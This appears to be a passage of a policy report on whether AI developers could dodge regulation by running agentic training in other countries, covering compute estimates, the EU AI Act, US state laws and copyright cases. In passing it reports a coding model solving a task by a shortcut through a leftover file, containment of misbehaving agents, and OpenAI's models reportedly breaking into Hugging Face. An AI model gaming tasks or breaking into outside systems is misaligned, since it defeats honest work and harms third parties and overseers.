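A developer can rent enough computing capacity for post-training in many countries if it is a small part of training, as it often was in 2024. DeepSeek spent 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million chip-hours on all post-training, less than 0.2%. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that until about September 2024, most language models used roughly 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training. Then developers found ways to get much more out of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they could increase reinforcement learning tenfold every four months, but it expected this growth to last little more than a year, because post-training would soon take up much of the total budget.

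The best figures from 2026 point to a much larger share, though none isolates reinforcement learning at a leading laboratory. Cursor says that 85% of the computation behind Composer 2.5, the successor to Composer 2, went into its own additional training and reinforcement learning, and the rest went into the Kimi base model. The 85% includes further pretraining, so it is an upper limit on reinforcement learning's share. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tests how best to divide a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, reinforcement learning's best share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Commercial models are thousands of times larger, and extra reinforcement learning barely improved one of the measures in the experiment's larger models, so the 32% is not a forecast for commercial models.

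Reinforcement learning also takes a larger share of chip time than of computation, because generating rollouts leaves much of a chip's capacity unused. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of models, estimates utilisation at 35% and 56% in two stages of reinforcement learning, compared with 85% in continued pretraining. In an analysis of development costs, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5% to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% in pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, if reinforcement learning accounts for a third of the operations, it takes half of the chip time.

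By a rough calculation, a developer running the agentic stage in a host country would need a very large site there, even with newer chips. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, which cites Anthropic's chief science officer. Suppose a model took exactly that many, and a third of them went into the agentic stage. Finishing the stage in two months would take about 51,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 12.5% of that speed. Newer chips are faster, so fewer would be enough.

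### What moving costs

A developer needs chips and power wherever it trains, so they add to the cost of moving only if they are more expensive or scarcer abroad. For a run like INTELLECT-3, which used 512 chips, they may not be. The largest training runs were already drawing well over 100 megawatts in 2025, according to Kryś and colleagues. That is about as much as 80,000 households use, and few sites can supply it. Post-training is now moving towards this scale, as pretraining did. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, says that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it requires. The simulated environments also take up room, and Cursor's system manages hundreds of thousands of them per cluster. Countries with suitable sites could therefore gain influence over AI development. Abungu, Malonza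 and Adan (2023) made this argument early on about India, Singapore and others in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome*.

Weights sent abroad could be stolen, and they already contain the results of pretraining, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone with access to the foreign machines might copy them, and so might a government with power over the data centre's operator. Moving only the rollouts does not remove the danger, because each group of machines that generates them needs the whole model. Scher and Thiergart include protecting weights against theft among the measures that need to start early because they will take years to develop. The public runs provide little evidence of how much this risk deters developers, since Prime Intellect gave INTELLECT-2 away and Cursor started from a model that anyone could download. A company with a secret base model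 has more to lose, but if it serves customers from data centres in the host country, it already keeps valuable weights there. Training there would also expose an unfinished model and the tasks and scoring programs used to train it, which competitors would like to see too.

A home country can make it illegal to send the starting weights abroad without an export licence. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued such a rule for unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but abandoned it in May, before companies had to comply. Most of the 2026 Claude models would have fallen below its threshold. A lower threshold would cover more of these transfers, but also ordinary ones, such as sending a finished model to a foreign data centre to serve customers there. The host country could also restrict the export of the finished weights, so a developer would need confidence in the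 laws of both countries.

**Staff and debugging.** Engineers already operate distant clusters over the internet, so most of them would not have to move. The host site needs technicians to replace faulty parts. Someone also has to watch what the model is learning. During Composer 2's training, the model began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments or to use only one of its tools, and Cursor added new rewards to correct such habits. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes subtler problems in the next model. When asked to rebuild a deleted function, it worked out part of the answer from a leftover file. Cursor's engineers caught this with automated monitoring, which they could use from any country as long as they had access to the logs.

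Splitting the stage between sites makes some faults harder to find. The trainer and the copies have to calculate almost identical results from the same weights, or the updates become unreliable. Cursor found that some approximate calculations made training break down after roughly a hundred updates, and it had to correct for small differences between the software running the copies and the software training the model. Different chips and connections at each site add to the work. Ruan and colleagues say newer chips are two to three times as fast as older ones, and recommend giving each machine a batch suited to its speed. If the whole stage moves to one modern data centre, these problems are much the same as they would be at home.

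**Isolation from the internet.** Some developers keep frontier training off the live internet so that a misbehaving agent cannot reach outside systems. Others restrict access, as Cursor does by sending all internet traffic from its training environments through a service that decides what they may reach. These rules make it harder to move only the agent's attempts at tasks abroad, because weights and rollouts have to travel between countries throughout the run. The developer could send them through a separate, tightly controlled channel that the agent cannot reach, but it would have to secure that channel too. Moving the whole stage to a sealed site abroad avoids the constant traffic, but the developer must then decide how much remote access to give its engineers at home, since every connection they use to supervise the run is also a possible way in or out.

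## How far today's AI laws reach training done abroad

None of the main AI laws in force in December 2026 requires developers to declare agentic training stages. Some require developers to give notice of very large training runs or keep records of how they trained a model, and these duties show how well a declaration duty might work if training moved abroad. Under the current texts, a suitable host country with weaker duties exists, so the argument's second premise is true. The third premise, that the laws of the home and market countries do not apply to a stage run elsewhere, is mostly false for a developer that sells in the European Union.

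### Supplying a model in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to companies that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*. The law applies because the model is supplied in the EU, and the article does not mention where the training computers were located.

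A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission enforces this part of the Act, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A developer places a model on the market when it first supplies it in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Downloads, apps and remote access over the internet all count as supply. An American developer that trains an agent in Japan and lets a customer in Berlin use it remotely therefore has to comply.

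The Commission also addresses indirect supply, where a developer sells a model only to a company outside the EU and that company builds it into a product for European customers. The developer is still responsible for the model unless it has clearly ruled out distribution and use in the EU. In that case, the company selling the product takes over the duties and would have to document training that somebody else carried out.

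A developer based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it supplies the model, which gives the Commission a contact there. Developers that publish their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless the model is in the Act's highest category, models with "systemic risk".

### The notice of a large run

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total operations for all training stages before pretraining starts, since they reserve their computers by then. So the notice can arrive months before the agentic stage begins.

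In its notification to the Commission, the developer must give the estimated number of operations, to two significant figures, and explain how it made the estimate. It does not have to describe the tasks, tools or rewards. A developer has a reason to add more only if it wants to argue that its model poses no systemic risk after all. In that case, the Commission strongly advises it to include any information that bears on the model's capabilities, such as the training techniques and the tools it expects the model to use.

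One accepted way to estimate the total is to multiply the number of chips N, the time L for which they run, their peak speed H and the share U of that speed they achieve:

C = N × L × H × U

In the earlier rough calculation, the agentic stage took about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which would be about three times the threshold even without any pretraining. The formula doesn't include location, so operations run in a host country count as much as those run at home.

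Whether the developer has to count rollouts also matters, since generating them can take most of the computing. The guidelines do not mention rollouts by name, but the Commission wants developers to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, including the generation of private synthetic data, even samples that are later discarded. Rollouts almost certainly count, because the model produces them for its own training. Computation used for testing or for training a separate reward model does not count. Suppose pretraining took 6 × 10²⁴ operations and the agentic stage took 5 × 10²⁴, of which 80% went into rollouts. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ with rollouts included, so the developer must notify the Commission. If rollouts were excluded, the total would be 7 × 10²⁴ and the developer would not have to notify it.

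### Whether later training makes a new model

In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run, and all later development by the same provider, or on its behalf, belongs to the same model. It therefore considers an agent that a developer trains abroad to be the same model the developer pretrained at home. A company that hires a contractor in the host country to develop a model is still the provider if it sells the model under its own name.

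Under this broad definition, a developer that has already notified the Commission of a model does not have to notify it again about a later agentic stage, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to know about agentic training. The definition may also give some developers extra time. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models into compliance if they placed them on the market before 2 August 2025, and the Commission applies this rule to a model's whole life. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4o in 2024 and later built the GPT-5 series on it. A literal reading of the guidelines would let such a developer treat a new agent as a model released before the cutoff.

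If an independent company does the later training, it becomes the provider of the modified model only if it changes the model significantly. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk.

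Composer 2.5 would pass this test easily, since Cursor's own training took more than five times as much computation as the Kimi base model. But if an independent company added an agentic stage of 2 × 10²⁵ operations to a base model that took 8 × 10²⁵, it would normally have no duty to notify the Commission or document what it did, because the stage is only a quarter of the original training. This holds even though the stage alone is twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The original developer would not have to describe the stage either, because it did not run it. Companies could exploit this by having a nominally independent partner do the agentic training. The Commission decides case by case who really made a modification, and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor.

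When the Commission published it, the one-third test mattered mostly for future modifications, because few were then large enough to meet it. The test has become more relevant as post-training has grown.

### Records of how the model was trained

*Article 53* of the Act requires providers to keep technical documentation that covers the training process and to give it to the authorities on request. They must also publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, though whether that law applies to training abroad is disputed.

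artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* lists what the documentation must contain. It includes the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the data, the computing power, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". For a model with systemic risk, the developer must also describe adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning, where applicable. It would be hard to describe an agentic stage honestly under these headings without mentioning reinforcement learning and, at least in general terms, the rewards. However, the annex does not ask whether the model learned to pursue goals over many steps, what tools it used in training or what environments it acted in. A developer could write two accurate paragraphs about reinforcement learning and leave the Commission unsure whether the tasks were mathematics problems or week-long software projects.

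The larger limitation is that the developer hands over this document only when someone asks for it. This makes it much weaker than a declaration, which an authority receives even if it suspects nothing. Developers that publish their weights under an open licence do not have to keep the document at all, unless the model poses systemic risk.

### The research exemptions

The Act exempts models that a developer creates and uses solely for scientific research and development, as well as research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. Yew and colleagues warn that the first exemption does not clearly exclude commercial research, so a company could label a project as research while knowing that its results might end up in products.

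The second exemption is in tension with the notice requirement. Because training is a development activity, a developer could argue that it owes no notice until it places the model on the market. The Commission evidently disagrees, since it expects notice from companies that are training, or planning to train, a large model "with a view to placing the model on the market". The Commission's guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act. The argument is stronger for a developer that has not decided whether to sell in the EU than for one that has set a launch date there.

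### How the Commission can enforce the Act

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, order them to reduce risks, and evaluate, restrict or recall their models. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If a developer does not notify the Commission of a model, the Commission can add the model to the systemic-risk category itself and fine the developer.

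The Commission has begun to use these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

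It is less clear whether the Commission can find out what happens in foreign data centres. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports a complaint by Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, that the EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The article also describes a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI developers, who may be the Commission's best source on training runs abroad.

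### American law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a total that expressly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Because the compute threshold is ten times the EU's, it excludes many important models, probably including most Claude models from 2026.

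The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, issue a report when they release a new model, and send the state confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). None of these documents has to explain how the developer trained the model.

SB 53's duties do not depend on training taking place in California, but the law does not state that they apply worldwide. California's courts, like those in Illinois, presume that state laws do not cover conduct outside the state. A company that runs its research from San Francisco would struggle to rely on this presumption just because it rented chips abroad. A foreign company with no staff in California would have a stronger case, at least until it offered its model there.

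New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions and explicitly limits them to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". If engineers in Manhattan direct a run in another country, the developer has arguably developed the model partly in New York. Selling the finished model to New Yorkers would bring it under the Act in any case. The Act also requires large developers to register with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there, and to renew every two years. The state learns from this which companies to watch, but not which models they have. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and New York has already opened registration, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in The Paypers.

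Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could check what a company reports about itself, which regulators in California and New York cannot do independently.

The federal government has had no equivalent since President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed, but never finalized, a rule to carry out the order that would have required quarterly reports from American citizens, residents and companies. The rule depended on who was training the model, so an American company would have had to report a large run in Japan, but a Japanese subsidiary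 probably would not have.

Federal politicians have also tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so developers still have to obey California's law unless a court or Congress overrides it. If Congress overrode it without creating a federal duty, US developers would have few domestic AI rules to avoid by training abroad.

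### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Few AI laws base their reach on effects in this way. Developers of systems whose training took at least 10²⁶ operations must manage risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry, but they could do so without describing their training tasks. Large foreign companies must also appoint a local representative. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is tiny by industry standards.

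China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China, wherever the models were trained. They expressly exclude developers that offer nothing to the Chinese public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. During inspections, officials can ask any provider to explain its training data and how its algorithms work. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the authorities can have it blocked.

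### What each law requires

The table covers the duties closest to a declaration of training. It leaves out Illinois, whose law resembles those of California and New York.

| Law | What the developer declares | When | Connecting factor | Does training location matter? | Must it disclose the training method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: notice | Estimated computing power | Within two weeks of knowing the model will pass 10²⁵ operations | Supply in the EU | No | No |
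| EU AI Act: documentation | Training process, data and design | On request | Supply in the EU | No | Yes, in general terms |
| California SB 53 | Risk framework, release reports, summaries of internal risks | Framework published and reviewed yearly; reports at release; summaries quarterly | None stated | Not expressly | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Registration, then much the same as California | Registration before the developer builds, deploys or operates a model in the state | Development, deployment or operation partly in New York | Only if nothing else links the model to the state | No |
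| South Korea AI Basic Act | Results of risk management | During the system's life | Effects on the Korean market or users | No | Not specifically |
| China interim measures | Security assessment and algorithm filing, for some services | Around launch | Service to the public in China | No | Partly, on request |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Planned and current large runs, safety tests | Before and during training | American persons and companies, under the proposed rule | No | No |

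None of the laws in the table depends purely on where the computers are. Lawmakers have mostly avoided that test, the only one developers could evade by renting a foreign data centre.

Developers currently have no duty to declare agentic training, so there is none for them to avoid by training abroad. The EU's documentation comes closest to what such a declaration would contain, but it does not distinguish reinforcement learning on a calculator from reinforcement learning on an entire computer system. Governments have started to write about agents, but mainly about how businesses should use them. Singapore's framework for agentic AI, issued in January 2026, is not binding. Prabhakar and colleagues report that existing policies often fail to address who is responsible for monitoring an agent and intervening when it acts through tools.

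### The gap before release

A duty tied to the sale of a model can begin months after the training it covers. Suppose a developer completes an agentic training stage in January, lets its own staff use the agent until September, and then releases it in Europe. The Commission may have known since the previous year that a run of a certain size was coming. But the developer has to produce documentation only for a model it places on the market, so the Commission may be unable to demand a description of the training for those eight months.

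Kwon and Casper call this kind of omission an internal-deployment gap and find versions of it in every law they examine. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to demonstrate compliance, asks them to manage risks throughout a model's life. But if a model stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the developer's safety procedures. The developer has to submit the detailed report on the model's capabilities and test results only when it markets the model.

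The European Commission has closed part of the gap. Its guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats this. An agent that decides which European users to suspend from a website would qualify. The guidelines do not define "essential", but an agent that helps researchers design the next model probably would not qualify, even though the developer's future products may depend heavily on its work.

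California and New York address internal use more directly by requiring quarterly summaries. They also require developers to review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines that word. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day in February. By March its abilities may have changed considerably, but if the company considers each change immaterial, it doesn't have to report them before the next summary. The state then gets the company's conclusions without the underlying test data.

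The period before a model's release matters because companies often give internal models more freedom than public ones. Staff may use versions without the usual refusals and let them read private code, change experimental software or start new training runs. Anthropic's chief executive has said that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code. An undeclared agent can therefore influence later models before any customer has used it.

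Regulators also have to know that a developer has a model worth asking about before they can request information on it. Kwon and Casper illustrate this problem with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025 that would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and weights. An internal model produces no customer complaints, press reviews or independent tests that might alert those officials.

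Requiring earlier disclosure could cause two problems. Developers experiment constantly, so a duty that covered every internal trial would burden harmless research. Disclosure could also expose details that are valuable to competitors. Kwon and Casper accept both concerns, but point out that nuclear inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time, and that other dangerous industries have found ways to show regulators their secrets without publishing them.

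This gap is a reason to worry less about arbitrage in particular. Under most of these laws, a developer can train an agent in its home country and use it privately for months without describing the training to anyone, so moving the training stage abroad would add little secrecy.

### Countries with no binding duty

A developer that still wanted a lenient host would have many to choose from. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. Most had adopted some policy on assessing risks, testing models, banning certain uses or reporting incidents. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and outside the EU no jurisdiction required model developers to carry out evaluations. Governments that wanted to examine models had usually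 set up bodies that could study them but had no power to act on the findings.

A country could require developers to declare their training without requiring them to evaluate their models, so the survey does not prove that these countries require no notice of any kind. Still, few of them probably require an account of agentic training when they do not even require a safety test.

Japan is a rich country with light AI rules. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on guidance, requests for information and publicity, and has no penalties for private companies, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. Singapore relies on voluntary tools, and Britain leaves AI mostly to its existing regulators. Japan and Britain are ordinary places for a large company to do business, which makes them more plausible hosts for training than a small island tax haven without spare electricity.

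A suitable host also needs enough chips. Japan's public ABCI 3.0 supercomputer has 6,128 recent chips, with a combined peak speed of 6.22 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. The agentic stage in the rough calculation needed about eight times that capacity, so a developer would have to find a much larger private cluster or let the run take well over a year.

The list of lenient countries will change. Schwab and colleagues note that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for providers in their sample, and that Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. A developer that builds a data centre abroad to avoid a rule risks the host country adopting one during the building's useful life. The risk is much smaller for a developer that rents capacity for a few months.

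A lenient host country helps a developer only if no stricter country's law also applies. Schwab and colleagues discuss an argument that companies will obey the EU's rules in Europe without improving what they do elsewhere, because they can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork. One reply is that the EU's code of practice covers the safety of the model itself, and making a separate model for each market would be expensive. The first argument seems stronger for a duty to declare training, since a declaration is paperwork. A developer could describe its training only to the Commission, which has to protect the trade secrets it receives. A home country that wanted the same information would probably need its own law.

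### The running example under current law

In the running example, suppose the home country A is the United States, the host country B is Japan and the market country C is Germany. The developer is a large company in California. Pretraining takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations and the agentic stage takes 4 × 10²⁵.

Before pretraining begins, the developer expects to use 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in total. If it already plans to sell in Germany, it must send that figure to the Commission within two weeks. The Commission does not learn that a third of the work will take place in Japan, or that this third will be used to train the model to act as an agent. Japan does not require a declaration. California's law covers the model because the total exceeds 10²⁶, but it requires only the company's assessment of the risks.

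The developer then brings the weights home and uses the agent internally. California receives a quarterly summary. The Commission has no clear right to the training documentation until the developer puts the agent on sale in Germany or uses it for something essential to its European services. After that, the Commission can ask how the developer trained the agent, and the developer can't refuse to answer on the grounds that the training took place in Japan.

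The outcome would be almost the same if the whole run had taken place in California. Where the developer sells affects what it can gain much more than where it trains. If it gave up the European market, the Commission would get neither the notice nor the documentation, and the developer would have to meet only California's requirements and, from 2027, New York's.

It could also change who runs the stage. Suppose an independent Japanese company licensed the base model, trained the agent on its own account and sold it in Germany. Its 4 × 10²⁵ operations would be half the compute of the original training, so it would have to notify the Commission and document its work. If it used only 2.5 × 10²⁵, it would be below the one-third threshold and would normally have no obligations to the Commission.

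## Copyright as a test: models trained abroad and supplied at home

Copyright owners have already tried to hold AI developers responsible in one country for training done in another. Copying a photograph or an article without permission can infringe copyright, and developers copy enormous numbers of both to train their models. But copyright is territorial, so British law covers copying in Britain but not in the United States. A developer that copies works abroad and supplies the finished model at home therefore creates much the same problem for copyright owners as an undeclared agentic stage would for a regulator.

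### Getty Images v Stability AI

Stability AI, a London company, released the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability in London's High Court the following year, alleging that it had trained the model on millions of Getty's pictures without a licence. According to DWF's *The first major UK ruling on generative AI and IP rights* (2025), Stability replied that all the training had taken place outside the UK, so UK law did not apply. The published description of the model's first version lists the computing location as Amazon's cloud in the eastern United States.

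Stability tried to have the training claim thrown out before trial. In December 2023, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith thought the evidence pointed to training abroad, but some of it conflicted, so she let the claim continue. Judge Chang had taken a similar approach to Google's servers in Illinois.

Getty eventually accepted that it had no evidence of any training or development in the UK and dropped its training claim, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. That also ended its claim under the database right, a separate protection for collections of data. Getty also dropped its copyright claim about the model's generated images after Stability started filtering users' prompts.

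The High Court therefore never decided whether training on copyright works without a licence is lawful in the UK. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that the judge later had wording added to a court order to make this clear. University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that a developer can avoid UK copyright law by training in another country. This is possible because copyright is territorial, and Stability's London headquarters made no difference. A declaration duty on British companies, by contrast, could have covered Stability wherever it rented its chips.

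### Importing the weights

A pirate who prints novels in another country does not break UK law by printing them, so the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 also restricts importing them. A business may not import an article that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, even if making it was legal in the country of origin.

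Getty applied this rule to Stable Diffusion's weights, which people in the UK could download. It argued that Stability would have infringed its copyright by making the weights in the UK (Adde, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, 2026), and had therefore imported an infringing copy. Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025) calls this a novel attempt to get around territoriality. If it had succeeded, downloading any generative model trained on unlicensed copyright material could have become unlawful in the UK.

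The judge rejected the claim on 4 November 2025. She accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so the rule could apply to a computer file as well as to a book. But she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and found that Stable Diffusion "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works". The model's weights are numbers produced by statistical training. Sidley's *The UK’s First Copyright vs. AI Decision* explains that even if Stability had made infringing copies while making the model, that did not make the finished model an infringing copy.

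Getty lost this part of the case because the court found that the model file did not contain copies of its photographs. Under the import rule, the court could disregard where Stability had made the weights. A claimant who could prove that a model had memorised particular photographs would have a better case. A week after the London judgment, a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs, and that this amounted to reproducing them. Whether a model contains copies may therefore depend on the model, the works and the court.

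The import claim concerned weights that people download, so even if it had succeeded, developers would still have had a way to contest liability. Many companies keep their weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. A developer could serve British customers this way from a data centre in Ireland and argue that it had imported nothing. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem because it treats remote access as supply.

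Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because some images generated by early versions of Stable Diffusion carried distorted Getty watermarks. This claim was about images that reached users in the UK, so it did not matter where Stability had trained the model.

### The appeal and the attempt to change the law

Mrs Justice Smith allowed Getty to appeal against her ruling on importation. The case went to the Court of Appeal in November 2026 (previewed in Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). The BPI, which represents British record companies, intervened over offshore training. Its members have the same interest as Getty, because a developer could copy their recordings abroad and supply the resulting model in the UK.

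The appeal cannot revive the training claim, which Getty withdrew. If Getty wins, training a model abroad will still not infringe UK copyright, but bringing the weights into the UK might. Developers would then have to choose between licensing the works and keeping the weights out of the country. If Getty loses, copyright owners will need Parliament to change the law.

In January 2025 the House of Lords voted to require developers of general-purpose models with links to the UK to comply with UK copyright law, regardless of where they had done the copying. The House of Commons removed the clause. The rule would have made a claim over importing the model unnecessary, since it would have applied whether or not the weights contained copies or ever entered the country.

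### Recital 106 of the EU AI Act

The EU has adopted a milder version of the same idea. Since 2019, EU law has allowed anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, which means analysing it automatically to find patterns. Owners can opt out, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting these opt-outs.

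The duty is in Article 53 of the Act. Recital 106, part of the explanatory introduction, states that it applies to every provider that places a model on the EU market, "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" behind its training took place. The stated reason is that no provider should gain an advantage in Europe by following lower copyright standards elsewhere. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) describes the recital's purpose as preventing regulatory arbitrage. EU legislators have therefore already written a provision against moving training abroad, though it covers copyright and not safety.

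MLex reports that João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, thinks the recital causes more confusion than clarity. He objects that copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where the copying takes place applies. Poesen (2025), in *Which Country's Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI*, derives the same starting point from the Rome II Regulation, which European courts use to decide which country's law applies to such disputes.

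Suppose a developer copies a French newspaper's archive onto computers in Virginia, although the newspaper has opted out. If EU copyright law does not cover copying in Virginia, the developer has not broken it, and could argue that its policy complies with EU copyright law because the developer ignores opt-outs only where that law does not apply. Article 53 does not expressly rule out this argument. Recital 106 does, but the EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly held that recitals are not binding and cannot justify reading an article against its wording.

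Defenders of the recital can reply that it does not need to create a duty because Article 53 already does. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) notes that the Act can apply "irrespective of where the model was developed or trained", and treats this separately from whose copyright law applies. On this view, the EU is setting a condition for sales in Europe, as it does with timber, rather than regulating copying in Virginia.

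The Court also uses recitals to choose between readings of an unclear article. Article 53 specifically mentions opt-outs, and most of the largest developers are American or Chinese. If training abroad were exempt, the duty would have little effect on these companies. This makes the recital's reading more plausible than the developer's, although the Court has yet to rule on the question.

If the recital's reading is correct, the European Commission could fine the developer for an inadequate policy. But the French newspaper still could not claim damages under French law for the copying in Virginia, because the AI Act does not make that copying an infringement of French copyright. This limitation would not matter for a declaration duty, because its purpose is to inform an authority, not to compensate anyone.

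### Like Company v Google

The first case about generative AI to reach the Court of Justice began when Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google in Hungary for using the publisher's articles both to train its chatbot Gemini and to answer questions. Like Company relied on a special EU right for press publishers, not on copyright in the articles. It had reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user asked Gemini to summarise the article, the chatbot added a 25-metre pool that the article did not mention (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*).

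The Hungarian court sent four questions to the Court of Justice, two of them about training. In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, recommended that the judges decline to answer the training questions. He considers them hypothetical because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publishers' right covers.

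*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) discusses training, including whether EU law can protect works against training carried out outside the Union, even though its main recommendation would let the judges decide the case without ruling on training abroad. Szpunar cautions that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional, and the judges are free to reject his advice. If they follow his main recommendation, the dispute over Recital 106 will remain unresolved until another case.

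His view of training inside the EU also affects how much a developer could gain by leaving. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), he considers that the text and data mining exception generally allows developers to train language models on protected works. If the judges agree, a developer that trains in Europe can use most public material without a licence, and the opt-out is the main restriction it could avoid by training elsewhere.

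Szpunar treats the chatbot's answers differently. Gemini can retrieve a news article while answering a question, and he thinks this may infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot gets past a paywall to reach the article, or if the answer follows the article's wording so closely that the reader no longer needs the original. He concludes that the EU can regulate this use without violating the territorial principle. The provider is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken effective measures against them. Like Company may still lose, since Szpunar doubts that the dolphin summary meets this test.

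Getty's trade mark claim and Szpunar's analysis of Gemini's answers both concern what a model delivers to users in the country whose law is at issue. A developer could not avoid either kind of claim by training the model in another country.

### Whether copyright law moves training

Developers say that copyright law influences where they train. OpenAI told the British government's consultation on copyright and AI that companies decide where to train partly based on local legal rules. OpenAI had an interest in saying this, because it wanted the UK to adopt a broad copyright exception for training.

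Some countries already have a copyright exception for data analysis. Since 2019, Japan has allowed copying for commercial and non-commercial data analysis, except where this would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. Singapore introduced an exception for computational data analysis in 2021. Developers using it must have lawful access to the works, but contracts cannot override it. Unlike the EU, neither country gives copyright owners a general right to opt out.

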